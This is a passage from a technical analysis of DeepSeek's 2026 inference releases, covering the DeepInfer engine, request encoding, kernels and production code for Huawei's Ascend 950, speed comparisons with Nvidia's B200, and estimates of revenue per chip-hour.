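Deciding how many machines to give each stage is harder. If many users upload long reports in the afternoon and ask for one-paragraph summaries, prefill queues grow while decode machines are mostly idle. In the evening, when people chat, the reverse may happen. An operator who fixes the proportion in advance will have idle chips for much of the day. 卜 reports that DeepSeek changes the proportion automatically as traffic changes.

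DeepInfer balances the load between experts within a group of chips, but it does not choose among several groups that each run a complete copy of the model. That choice involves a trade-off, because the least busy copy may not have the user's cache. A shared store like 3FS makes the choice easier, since any machine can load the global cache from it. The local cache, however, stays in the memory of particular machines for 180 seconds. More than 98% of requests hit the local cache, so DeepSeek's balancer must nearly always send an active conversation to a machine that can reach its cache. The two withheld systems therefore probably depend on each other, which would make it hard to publish either alone.

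The main open tool for this work is Nvidia's Dynamo. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) uses it to coordinate prefill and decode machines running SGLang and to send requests to the machines that already hold their caches. Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* gives settings for running the previous model on just 12 B200 chips, eight for prefill and four for decode. That setup moves the caches with NIXL, Nvidia's software for transferring data between machines.

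vLLM's recommended settings for V4.1-Flash have Dynamo keep a session on the same prefill engine for up to four hours, because that engine has the session's cache in its main memory. vLLM's own router can do something similar. Keeping sessions in one place is a reasonable substitute for a shared store, but it makes load harder to balance. If several heavy users are on one engine, the router has to leave them there or give up their caches.

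All these tools already work with vLLM or SGLang. Anyone who wants to use them with DeepInfer will probably have to write the connecting code.

### Who can use the release

DeepInfer's hardware requirements exclude most potential users. It runs only V4.1-Flash, by default in the version that DeepSeek updated on 17 October, and it needs Blackwell or Ascend 950 chips. To run efficiently, it needs 64 of them for prefill and 64 for decode. At 100 requests per chip, a 64-chip decode group needs 6,400 requests in progress at once, and few companies have enough customers for a single model to generate that many.

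vLLM's guide to the same model covers a much wider range. It has settings for nine kinds of Nvidia and AMD chip, including the older H200, and for some very small systems:

| Chips | Arrangement | Reported capacity or test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB300, in a workstation | Lookup tables and some experts in main memory | 90 tokens a second for one user, about 420 in total for 16 |
| 4 H200 | Lookup tables in main memory | Room for about 20 million tokens of cache on each chip |
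| 8 GB200 | 4 for prefill, 4 for decode | Smallest tested system with separate stages |
| 40 GB300 | 24 for prefill, 16 for decode | Test with 9,888 clients |
| 64 GB300 | 32 for prefill, 32 for decode | Test with 10,888 clients |

None of this contradicts DeepSeek, which wrote about the smallest efficient system, not the smallest possible one. The workstation generates 420 tokens a second, less than a quarter of what each of DeepSeek's older H800s averaged in February 2025, even though the H800s ran a model that used more than twice as many parameters per output token. This is partly because the workstation's batches are small and partly because its chip has to fetch some of the experts from slower memory. A company that wants to keep its data in its own building may accept the lower throughput.

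The day after the release, PyTorchKR put "only offline inference" in its headline and advised teams that need an API now to use vLLM or SGLang, which both already support the model.

That advice seems sound for anyone with ordinary hardware. By the time DeepInfer came out, vLLM's developers had built their own version of decoder replay. Their guide mentions a fault in builds from before 13 October, which suggests that the feature was new then but coming into use. They had also added DSpark, including its method of choosing which drafts to check. But they turn that method off on AMD chips and in their settings for large B300 and GB300 systems that run prefill and decode separately. In those cases DeepInfer may still have an advantage, though DeepSeek itself estimates that it is small.

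A cloud company with hundreds of Blackwell chips and its own cache and routing software could fit DeepInfer into its service. Research groups with the right chips could use it for large offline jobs. Its widest use may be as a reference. The developers of vLLM and SGLang spent months in 2025 reconstructing details that DeepSeek's overview left out, such as how to order tokens between one kernel and the next. Now they can look up how DeepSeek's engineers solved such problems, even if they never run the program.

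### Turning API requests into tokens

DeepSeek released deepseek-recipe on the same day, and it may help more hosts than the engine does. An API request is a structured list of instructions, earlier messages, tool descriptions and settings, but a model takes only a sequence of tokens. The host has to convert the request into tokens in the format the model learned during training, with special markers between the parts, and then convert the model's output back.

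Small differences in this conversion can change the results. V4.1-Flash, for example, has a setting for how much it should reason before answering, from 1 to 100. The host writes the number into the start of the prompt. Most customers choose a named level instead of a number, and the names don't mean the same thing everywhere. vLLM follows an encoder that DeepSeek had already published, and its guide warns that DeepSeek's API uses different values:

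| Level in the request | DeepSeek's API | Published encoder and vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| low | 50 | 25 |
| high | 75 | 50 |
| xhigh | Not offered | 75 |
| max | 100 | 100 |

A customer who asks for high effort gets an effort value of 75 from DeepSeek and 50 from a host that uses vLLM's defaults. DeepSeek found that values of 60 to 80 give most of the accuracy of 100 for well under half the tokens, so the host's value is just below the useful range. The host's customer might well conclude that it is running a damaged or cheaper copy of the model, even though the weights are the same.

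Differences also arise from how hosts handle conversation history. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4 Encoding* documents the code that vLLM's developers wrote for the previous models. When a user sends a new message, the code can remove the model's reasoning from its earlier answers but keep the answers. It keeps all user messages and tool results, but deletes older messages marked as coming from the developer. A host that left the old reasoning in would send the model a longer prompt in an unfamiliar form. This wouldn't cause a crash, so the host might never notice that the answers had become slightly worse.

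Such differences also affect the cache, because a stored cache is valid only up to the first changed token. If a host's software sometimes adds a space near the start of our agent's prompt, the host can reuse almost none of the 98,000 stored tokens whenever the spacing changes.

According to 卜, deepseek-recipe accepts requests in three widely used formats: OpenAI's Chat Completions and Responses, and Anthropic's Messages. It first finds the special markers, then encodes the ordinary text between them in parallel, which saves time with long prompts. This works because no token extends across a marker. It also interprets the output while the model is still writing. V4.1-Flash puts its tool calls in tags, and a tag can arrive in several pieces, so the program has to hold back a piece until it is clear whether it belongs to a tool call or to text that the user should see.

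DeepSeek says deepseek-recipe does the same processing as the official API, so other hosts should get the same behaviour. Because it deals only with text and tokens, a host should also be able to use it in front of vLLM or SGLang, without needing 128 Blackwell chips.

### What had changed since April 2025

In April 2025, DeepSeek said it could not publish its engine because the code was a heavily altered copy of an old version of vLLM, depended on internal infrastructure and would take too many people to maintain.

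DeepInfer is a framework in its own right, which largely solves the problem of the old code. It will still be hard for outsiders to adapt to other models, but operators don't have to adapt it to serve V4.1-Flash.

The dependence on internal infrastructure remains, and Riley notes that DeepSeek gave this same explanation again in October 2026. DeepSeek has separated the code that needs its cluster from the code that doesn't. It released only libraries in 2025 and has now released the engine, but not the cache manager or the load balancer. This division makes some sense, because a program that manages 100 PiB on DeepSeek's storage machines would need many changes before it could run elsewhere. It also withholds the part that matters most for the price of agent traffic, so it is hard to tell from outside whether DeepSeek's motive is technical or commercial.

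DeepSeek has promised to publish the code for its future models, along with later performance improvements, which commits it to long-term maintenance. The narrow scope makes this promise easier to keep. DeepSeek has to support one model on two families of chip, and it needs most of that work for its own service anyway. It does not have to support other companies' caches, routers or older hardware. The obvious test is whether DeepSeek adds the code to run V4.1-Pro, a larger model it announced in September, to DeepInfer.

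## The releases for Huawei's Ascend chips

DeepInfer could run on Huawei's Ascend 950 from its first day because DeepSeek had published Ascend versions of its main kernels and libraries three weeks earlier, on 30 September 2026. On 1 December, DeepSeek added the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash to its customers on those chips. Both releases took a lot of new programming because a kernel written for an Nvidia chip does not run on a Huawei chip.

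### Why kernels do not simply move

DeepSeek's 2025 libraries depend on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. CUDA includes a programming language, a compiler and ready-made libraries for common operations. Huawei has its own toolkit, CANN, and a kernel language, Ascend C. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* points out that DeepSeek would have to replace every call to Nvidia's libraries in its training code. Huawei's communication library differs from Nvidia's in its interface, its speed and how it handles failures, and a small mistake there can ruin a training run without producing an error message.

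Kernels are harder still, because a fast kernel has to be tailored to its chip. *TileLang* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists four things the programmer has to work out: which of the chip's threads handles which data, how to arrange the data in memory, which special instructions to use, and how to fetch the next data while the chip calculates.

An Nvidia SM contains both matrix units and ordinary arithmetic units. The Ascend 950 has separate matrix cores and vector cores, which can each run their own program, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). In attention, the matrix cores compare queries with keys, the vector cores turn the resulting scores into weights, and the matrix cores then use the weights to add up the values. An Ascend kernel has to pass results between them quickly enough to keep both types of core busy, so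 a line-by-line translation of FlashMLA would probably be slow.

AMD's experience gives an idea of how much a missing kernel can slow a model. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, Shan and colleagues tested it on AMD's MI355X and got one or two tokens a second per user. Within a month, AMD's engineers had raised throughput more than 100-fold on the same chip, almost entirely by replacing general-purpose code with proper kernels.

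### TileLang

Programmers can reduce this work by writing kernels in a higher-level language and letting a compiler handle the details of the chip. OpenAI's Triton takes this approach, but it automates most of the management of threads and memory, which Wang and colleagues say limits experts who want the highest possible speed. They developed TileLang, mainly at Peking University and Microsoft Research, to let programmers control threads and memory themselves when they want to.

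A TileLang program is a piece of Python that describes how blocks of data, called tiles, move through the chip's memory and what the chip calculates with them. Wang and colleagues use matrix multiplication as their example. Take two matrices, A and B, with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns each. Every number in the result depends on a whole row of A and a whole column of B, or 2,048 numbers. If the chip fetched them from its main memory afresh each time, it would read

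1,024 × 1,024 × 2,048 ≈ 2.1 billion numbers.

The TileLang program divides the result into 64 tiles of 128 by 128. For each tile, the chip does the following:

1. It reserves space in its small, fast on-chip memory for a piece of A, a piece of B and the result tile.
2. It copies in a piece of A (128 by 32) and a piece of B (32 by 128), multiplies them and adds the product to the result tile.
3. It repeats this 32 times, until it has used all 1,024 columns of A.
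4. It copies the finished tile to main memory.

Each repetition reads 8,192 numbers, so the whole multiplication reads 64 × 32 × 8,192 ≈ 16.8 million, which is 128 times fewer.

The repeated step takes four lines of TileLang: two copies, a multiplication and a loop. A setting in the loop makes the chip fetch the next pieces while it multiplies the current ones. The compiler assigns the threads and adds the instructions that make the chip wait for each copy to arrive. 雷峰网 reports that the complete kernel takes about 30 lines, compared with more than 500 in ordinary CUDA.

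To support another chip, developers add a back end, the part of the compiler that produces code for that chip. TileLang produces CUDA code for Nvidia's chips and Ascend C for Huawei's. It therefore relies on the chipmakers' software and doesn't replace it, although 龙 presents it as a Chinese rival to CUDA in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*.

雷峰网 also says that one set of code can run on every chip. That may be true of a simple kernel, but it is doubtful for a fast one, since a tile size that suits one chip's memory may not suit another's. In a statement carried in 杨's *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (2026), DeepSeek makes the narrower claim that every TileLang kernel used in its training has a high-performance counterpart on Ascend. Those counterparts could be separate versions.

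DeepSeek was using TileLang by September 2025, when it published TileLang kernels with the experimental version of V3.2. 雷峰网 reports that the kernel that selects tokens for V3.2's sparse attention was 2 to 20 times as fast as the standard version in PyTorch, the most widely used AI programming library. By the time of V4, DeepSeek had written most of its training kernels in TileLang. It also contributed improvements to TileLang, which is open source.

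DeepSeek says that TileLang can reach the limit of the hardware. AMD's engineers first used it to replace the very slow attention code for V4-Pro, but switched to a Triton kernel in a later update that raised the speed again.

### The components of 30 September

DeepSeek released the Ascend version of TileLang alongside five other components. It said all of them matched components it had already published for Nvidia's chips.

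| Component | What it does on the Ascend 950 |
|---|---|
| TileLang | Compiles kernels into Ascend C |
| DeepGEMM | Matrix multiplication |
| DeepEP | Exchange of data between many chips |
| TileKernels | Simpler calculations and memory operations |
| FlashMLA | Sparse attention |
| DeepSelect | Selection of items from a larger set |

V4.1-Flash has to make such selections all the time, both of experts and of cache entries for long-range attention.

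In September DeepSeek said only that the components came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests, but it gave more detail when it updated FlashMLA in November. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026) reports 425 trillion operations a second in prefill, or 98.5% of the hardware's maximum, and 372 trillion in decode, or 86.1%. The update also included a kernel that combines attention with the small operations before and after it, so the chip can avoid writing intermediate results to main memory and reading them back.

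These percentages mean that the kernels use most of the chip's capacity, but the chip itself is slower than Nvidia's B200. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, gives DeepSeek's figures for the same kind of attention on the B200 as 1,350 trillion in prefill and 1,024 trillion in decode, roughly three times the Ascend figures. According to 赵, DeepEP reached 90% to 95% of the possible bandwidth in November, but only with 8 to 32 chips. DeepSeek recommends at least 64 for decode.

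### Huawei's part

In the September announcement, DeepSeek thanked Huawei's engineers for their unreserved support and said that the two companies had optimised calculation and communication together. DeepSeek had already described V4 as optimised for Ascend when it released the preview on 24 April, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Shan and colleagues report that part of DeepSeek's API had run on Huawei's chips since that day. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software had worked from the start.

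Shan and colleagues also examined a recording of V4-Flash running on 16 Ascend chips, which shows some of what Huawei contributed. Before each decode pass, an engine must divide the attention work among the cores, and the best division depends on the length of every request. Engines often do this planning on the machine's main processor. Huawei moved it to small general-purpose processors inside the Ascend chip, where it overlaps with other work and adds almost no time. The chip also has a separate unit for communication, so exchanges between chips don't have to occupy the cores that do the calculations, whereas on Nvidia's H800, DeepEP's high-throughput kernels used 18% of those cores.

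Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the arrangement as a trade in which Huawei supplies the chips and basic software, and DeepSeek supplies a demanding model and the engineers to make it run well. This seems to describe the code accurately, since DeepSeek's TileLang compiles to Huawei's Ascend C and neither layer would be much use here without the other.

The companies also worked together on a system of 128 closely connected Ascend 950 chips. A system of this size can hold the largest expert group that DeepSeek recommends for decode, but the exchange of tokens would be slow if it had to cross an ordinary network. Suppose each chip has 100 requests with one token each, every token goes to six experts, and a token is a list of 5,120 one-byte numbers. The chip has to send

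100 × 6 × 5,120 bytes ≈ 3.1 MB

to the experts in every layer. On the 50 GB-a-second network between DeepSeek's H800 machines, this would take about 61 microseconds. 快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026) gives Huawei's figure for the links of the Ascend 950DT as 2 TB a second, which would reduce the time to about 1.5 microseconds. At such speeds the fixed delay of starting a transfer probably matters more than the amount of data.

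The 950DT is one of two versions of the chip, which have the same processor but different memory. The 950PR has cheaper memory and is meant mainly for prefill, which needs less memory bandwidth. The 950DT is meant for decode and training, and has 144 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4 TB a second, half that of Nvidia's B200.

### The production code of 1 December

DeepSeek said in its December announcement, carried in 金融界's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), that it had improved the kernels, communication, memory management and scheduling on Ascend. It called the code production-grade. 赵 compares the code to a final assembly of parts that DeepSeek had developed separately, and mentions three additions: asynchronous scheduling, SWA Bounded Replay and deterministic sampling, which makes the random choice of each token repeatable.

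Bounded replay could make the largest difference. If the October code for Ascend had to use exact replay in the decoder, a 200-token message in a long conversation would have taken about eight times as much calculation as it does with bounded replay. DeepInfer's features for repeatable output worked only on Nvidia's chips in October, and deterministic sampling brings some of that capability to Ascend.

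The public code is still slightly slower than DeepSeek's own. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* reports that DeepSeek left a hand-tuned piece of machine code out of the public FlashMLA. Without it, the attention kernel for decode is 5% to 10% slower and the whole system up to 5% slower. DeepSeek promotes TileLang as a way to reach the limits of the hardware, but it still tunes an important kernel by hand.

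According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. In theory, a Chinese cloud company with Ascend chips can so start from DeepSeek's code instead of adapting an engine built for CUDA. Chu (2026) writes in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that this adaptation has until now been slow and expensive for Ascend users.

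### Two hours of traffic

With the code, DeepSeek published figures from two hours of its live service on 950DT chips. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) and 赵 give the following:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average input per request | 98,440 tokens |
| Median time to first token | 277 ms |
| Time to first token that 90% of requests stay within | 459 ms |
| Output speed for each request | 137.9 tokens a second |
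| Cache hit rate | 97.2% |
| Input per chip in prefill, without cache hits | 26,030 tokens a second |
| Input per chip in prefill, with cache hits | 929,600 tokens a second |

DeepSeek also put the revenue at 118 yuan per chip per hour. A 300-token answer takes about 2.2 seconds after the first token appears, compared with around 14 seconds on the H800 service of February 2025, which used a model with more active parameters.

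The two input figures describe the same work. With a hit rate of 97.2%, the chips have to process only 2.8% of the input, so

26,030 / 0.028 ≈ 929,600.

An average request has 98,440 × 0.028 ≈ 2,760 new tokens, and a chip can process about 9.4 such requests a second. The other 95,680 tokens of each request come from the cache. DeepSeek counts them because customers pay for them too.

When the hit rate is this high, a small change in it has a large effect on the total. At 95%, the same chip doing the same amount of computation would handle 520,600 tokens a second, or 44% fewer. With no cache, it would handle 26,030. The total at the higher hit rate therefore depends mostly on users repeatedly sending the same long prompts, and on the cache store that DeepSeek has not published.

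The 26,030 is more informative about the chip and the software. With about 8 billion active parameters per input token and two operations for each, this speed requires

26,030 × 8 billion × 2 ≈ 416 trillion operations a second,

not counting attention. 钛媒体 gives the chip's 8-bit peak as 804 trillion. A live service that uses half of a chip's theoretical peak in prefill is doing well.

The snapshot is a poor guide to other kinds of use. The cache barely helps with a new 98,440-token document, which takes 3.8 seconds of one chip's time to process instead of about 0.1 seconds. A service with many short chats would have a different balance between prefill and decode. Two hours are also too short to show how the system handles failures or the change from day to night. The announcement gives no speeds for the October code, so it is hard to tell how much faster the December changes made it.

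### Comparison with Nvidia's chips

The second column of DeepSeek's table is for an unnamed competitor, which 赵 thinks is Nvidia's B200 or GB200 because DeepInfer supports that generation of Nvidia's chips. Dale (2026) writes in *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* that the competitor's figures come from public benchmarks, so the table does not compare two services under the same live traffic.

DeepSeek's repository allows a better comparison because it has charts of both chips under the same settings. The experts are spread over 64 chips, the texts are about 130,000 tokens long, and three tokens are drafted per pass, with an assumed acceptance rate of 75%. The values are approximate because 钛媒体 read them off the charts. Dividing the values in the table below by the number of requests gives the speed for each user.

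| Requests per chip | Ascend 950DT, tokens a second | B200, tokens a second | Ascend as share of B200 | Per user, Ascend | Per user, B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 338 | 363 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% | 294 | 350 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 213 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 71 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 39 | 108 |

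With eight requests per chip, the Ascend nearly matches the B200, even though its memory is only half as fast and its 8-bit arithmetic is less than a fifth as fast. Both chips must therefore spend much of each pass on something other than memory access and arithmetic, probably on starting kernels and exchanging small messages, where good software helps most.

As the number of requests grows, the hardware matters more, and the Ascend falls to 36% of the B200's speed. 钛媒体 attributes the widening gap to memory, but memory alone would leave the Ascend at about half of the B200's speed, so arithmetic speed probably explains the rest. At 256 requests per chip, the 64 chips check about 65,500 tokens in each pass, including drafts. Each expert receives about 1,000 of them, far more than enough to keep the Ascend's arithmetic units busy.

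The relevant measure of how much of a B200's work an Ascend can do depends on how DeepSeek runs its service. 钛媒体 notes that the 138 tokens a second in the snapshot are close to the Ascend's speed with 64 requests per chip, and concludes that the Ascend does 47% of a B200's work in practice. This compares the chips at the same number of requests, where the B200's users get their text twice as fast. If an operator gave B200 users the same 138 tokens a second, each B200 could handle roughly 200 requests and produce about 26,000 tokens a second. The Ascend would then do about a third of the B200's work, which is the fairer figure for an operator who has to promise a certain speed.

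In prefill, the ratio hardly changes with the load. 钛媒体 reads 29,900 to 31,900 tokens a second for the Ascend and 79,500 to 87,500 for the B200, so the Ascend reaches about 37% of the B200's speed. By the same calculation as before, the Ascend uses up to 63% of its 8-bit peak and the B200 only 31%. The Ascend comes closer to the B200 than its specifications suggest because DeepSeek's code leaves much of the B200's capacity unused, and a future version of DeepInfer could widen the gap again. The live service's 26,030 tokens a second is a little below the Ascend's benchmark, as expected with real traffic. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) gives similar ratios from DeepSeek's figures, 33% for prefill and 42% for decode.

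All these comparisons rest on DeepSeek's own measurements or on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no independent test of DeepInfer on the 950DT. Shan and Patel tested a 950PR in October, but they measured basic properties such as memory latency, not the speed of a served model. They also found that Huawei sells the 950 in many variants, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because many of the chips it makes fall short of the full specification. Hosts that use a weaker variant can't expect the speeds DeepSeek reports.

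Because the code is public, others can now run it on their own Ascend chips. TechNode reported on 1 December that Huawei's cloud business was bringing its Ascend 950 service to overseas markets, so people outside China may soon be able to test the code too.

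## What DeepSeek's published revenue figures show

DeepSeek published the Ascend code together with a revenue figure of 118 yuan per chip per hour. It had previously published a theoretical profit margin of 545% in March 2025 and revenue of $38 per hour per GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual name for an AI chip like Nvidia's) in October 2026. All three figures are based on multiplying the number of tokens DeepSeek could process by a list price, not on money it received.

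| | March 2025 | October 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 545% profit over cost | $38 per GPU-hour | 117.9 yuan per chip-hour |
| Dollars per chip-hour | 12.91 | 38 | About 17.70 |
| Chip | Nvidia H800 | Not stated | Ascend 950DT |
| Model | V3 and R1 | V4.1-Flash | V4.1-Flash |
| Prices | R1's full price for every token | Off-peak | Off-peak |
| Input found in the cache | 56.3% | Not stated | 97.2% |
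| Load | Average of one real day | Not stated | 80% of full load, assumed |
| Cost | $2 per chip-hour, assumed | Not stated | Not stated |

Only the 2025 disclosure includes a cost, so it is the only one from which anyone can calculate a margin.

### The 545% margin

DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 machines, with eight H800s each, on the day it described. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each chip, which gives a daily cost of

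226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072.

To get the revenue, it charged every token at the price of R1:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and the $73 difference comes from rounding the token counts. The margin is then

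(562,027 − 87,072) / 87,072 ≈ 545%.

This figure is profit divided by cost. Companies more often divide profit by revenue, which would give 84.5%. The day's revenue comes to $12.91 for each of the 43,536 chip-hours used.

The arithmetic is right, but the revenue is hypothetical. DeepSeek wrote that its actual revenue was "substantially lower" because V3 was much cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* extends the theoretical figure to just over $200 million a year, which is hypothetical for the same reasons.

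DeepSeek didn't publish the share of tokens that customers paid for. It had to collect 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover the rent. If half the tokens were free and customers paid half of R1's price on average for the rest, it would have received about $140,500 a day, 61% more than the rent. But the free chatbot was so popular that its users may well have accounted for much more than half of the tokens.

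The cost is easier to check. At $2 an hour per chip, an eight-chip machine costs $16 an hour. At the speeds DeepSeek reported, that is about $0.30 per million output tokens and $0.14 per million input tokens that were not in the cache. LMSYS's estimate of $0.20 for output is reasonably close, though it assumes the same rent.

DeepSeek's cost figure also includes only the machines the service was using at any given time. A company with no research to run at night would have had to pay for the peak number of 278 machines around the clock, or $106,752 a day, which would lower the margin to 426%.

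### The size of the October cluster

快科技 points out that DeepSeek published the $38 figure but not the number of clusters or chips, so its total revenue is unknown. However, the size of the one cluster that processes 155 trillion tokens a day can be estimated from DeepSeek's prices and an assumption about the traffic.

DeepSeek based the $38 on the off-peak price of its API, but 卜 says it was the off-peak price of electricity. Riley describes it simply as off-peak pricing, and 刘 quotes DeepSeek's term, 谷价, literally "valley price". Chinese uses the same word for cheap night-time electricity, which probably explains the mistake. The price of electricity would change what it costs to run the chips, but not what customers pay for tokens.

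刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek宣布降价！最高降幅60%*, lists off-peak prices per million tokens of 0.02 yuan for cached input, 1 yuan for other input and 4 yuan for output, which correspond to the dollar prices that Franzen reported. Prices double at peak times, which are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays, or 35 of the week's 168 hours. If traffic were even throughout the week, DeepSeek's actual prices would raise the $38 to about $46, so using only off-peak prices is cautious.

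DeepSeek did not publish the mix of tokens in October. 龙, in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*, reports an estimate by an investment researcher who posts as Zephyr: 97% cached input, 2% other input and 1% output. A million tokens would then earn

0.97 × $0.003 + 0.02 × $0.15 + 0.01 × $0.60 ≈ $0.0119,

and 155 trillion tokens would earn about $1.85 million a day. At $38 an hour, one chip earns $912 a day, so the cluster would have around 2,000 chips.

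The result depends heavily on the mix:

| Cached input | Other input | Output | Revenue a day | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.5% | 0.5% | $1.5 million | 1,600 |
| 97% | 2% | 1% | $1.8 million | 2,000 |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | $3.4 million | 3,800 |
| 73% | 26% | 1% | $7.3 million | 8,000 |

The last row uses the lowest cache share that fits the size of DeepSeek's cache store and the time it keeps each cache.

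One piece of evidence favours the smaller clusters. When DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash, it invited companies that wanted to run the model at scale to get in touch if they had about 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster. It did not say its own cluster was that size, but it presumably had in mind a set-up it knew worked.

The $38 figure does not help to choose between the rows, because revenue per chip changes little with the proportion of prefill and decode chips. 龙 gives maximum speeds per chip of 80,000 uncached input tokens a second in prefill and 16,000 output tokens a second in decode. At these speeds, a prefill chip would earn about $43 an hour from new input, and a decode chip about $35 from output. Cached input adds some revenue, and periods below full speed reduce it. With Zephyr's mix, the cluster would need about 1,570 chips at full speed and earn $49 per chip-hour. Zephyr assumes that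 the real service runs at 80% of that speed, which gives $39, almost exactly DeepSeek's figure. The $38 is therefore credible as a measure of what the chips can process.

### The 118 yuan on Ascend

DeepSeek's yuan and dollar prices imply an exchange rate of 6.67 yuan to the dollar, so 117.9 yuan is about $17.70. 赵 reports that DeepSeek calculated the yuan figure for a load of 80%. DeepSeek measured the speeds but assumed the 80% load, as 大G看科技, a technology blogger, points out in *DeepSeek：昇腾每小时118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (2026).

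Most of this can be checked using the speeds that 凤凰网科技 reported. At full load, a prefill chip processes 26,030 new tokens a second, or 93.7 million an hour, for which customers pay 93.7 yuan. It also takes in 3.25 billion cached tokens an hour, worth another 65.1 yuan. The hourly total is 158.8 yuan, or 127 yuan at 80% load.

A decode chip earns less than a prefill chip. In DeepSeek's benchmark with 64 requests, it produced 8,400 output tokens a second, worth 121 yuan an hour, or 97 yuan at 80% load. The published average of 117.9 yuan would fit a service with about 70% of its chips in prefill. Output would then make up only about 0.4% of all tokens, close to the first row of the table of cluster sizes.

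Cached tokens are cheap, but there are so many of them that they raise a prefill chip's revenue by 69% with almost no extra computation. 大G看科技 concludes that cached input brings in 41% of the 118 yuan and new input the other 59%. These shares exclude output revenue. If 70% of the chips do prefill, output brings in about a quarter of total revenue, cached input about 31% and new input about 44%.

DeepSeek put the revenue of an unnamed competing chip, probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, at 318.1 yuan, so the Ascend earns 37.1% as much. This ratio lies between the ratios for prefill and decode speed that 中财网 gave. 大G看科技 treats 37.1% as the break-even point for cost. If an hour on the Ascend costs less than 37.1% of an hour on the competitor, the Ascend earns more for each yuan spent. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* estimates that in July 2026 a chip in a GB200 system cost the cloud company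 that owned it $1.86 an hour. At that cost, the break-even point for an Ascend would be about $0.69 an hour.

DeepSeek has not published the cost of an Ascend, so outsiders can't tell whether the chip meets this condition. The comparison also matters less to a Chinese company that can't get the Nvidia chips. For such a company, the Ascend is worth running as long as customers pay more than it costs.

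The competitor's 318.1 yuan is about $48, a quarter more than the $38 DeepSeek reported in October for its own cluster, which ran the same model at the same prices. DeepSeek took the competitor's speeds from public benchmarks, which are usually higher than speeds in live service. If the October cluster consists of Nvidia chips, an Ascend earns about 47% as much as one of them, rather than the 37% calculated from the competitor's figure.

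### The same traffic at other prices

Revenue per chip-hour depends on prices as much as on efficiency. DeepSeek changed the prices of its Flash models twice in the weeks before it published the $38. Here is what the October traffic would have earned at each set of off-peak prices that 刘 reports, assuming Zephyr's mix:

| Yuan per million tokens | Cached input | Other input | Output | Revenue per chip-hour |
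|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August increase | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | $28 |
| August to 10 September | 0.05 | 1.5 | 4.5 | $59 |
| From 10 September | 0.02 | 1 | 4 | $38 |

The chips do the same work in every row. In practice, customers would have sent fewer tokens at the higher prices.

Prices also distort the comparison between 2025 and 2026. Revenue per chip-hour rose about threefold, from $12.91 to $38, even though R1's prices were far higher than those of V4.1-Flash. At the off-peak prices of October 2026, the traffic of February 2025 would have earned $141,726 a day, or $3.26 per chip-hour. At constant prices, revenue per chip-hour therefore rose nearly 12-fold.

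The October traffic would have earned even more at R1's prices, around $540 per chip-hour, or 42 times the 2025 figure. R1 customers paid 47 times as much for cached input, and most of the October traffic was cached. The lower estimate is more realistic, because customers would be unlikely to resend 98,000 tokens with every small step of a task at R1's prices.

Even the 12-fold increase doesn't isolate DeepInfer's effect. The chips in the later cluster are probably much faster. V4.1-Flash also uses far fewer parameters per token than V3 and R1 did, and more of the input comes from the cache. No one can separate these effects from the improvement in the engine using only the published figures.

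### From revenue to profit

腾讯科技 calls the $38 theoretical billing revenue. It would come to more than $330,000 per chip over a year, but DeepSeek did not fully disclose the cluster's hardware, what it costs, what share of the traffic is paid or how the company records revenue. 腾讯科技 also warns other companies not to expect $38 merely from installing DeepInfer on some GPUs. Tencent owns the publication. 刘 reports that Tencent also invested about 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek and is its largest outside shareholder from the first funding round. Tencent would benefit from a more flattering account, so the publication's caution carries some weight.

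To show how much depends on paying customers, 腾讯科技 imagines a host whose chips cost $10 an hour with everything included:

| Share of the $38 that customers pay for | Revenue per chip-hour | Left after $10 of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 26.3% | $10 | $0 |
| 50% | $19 | $9 |
| 100% | $38 | $28 |

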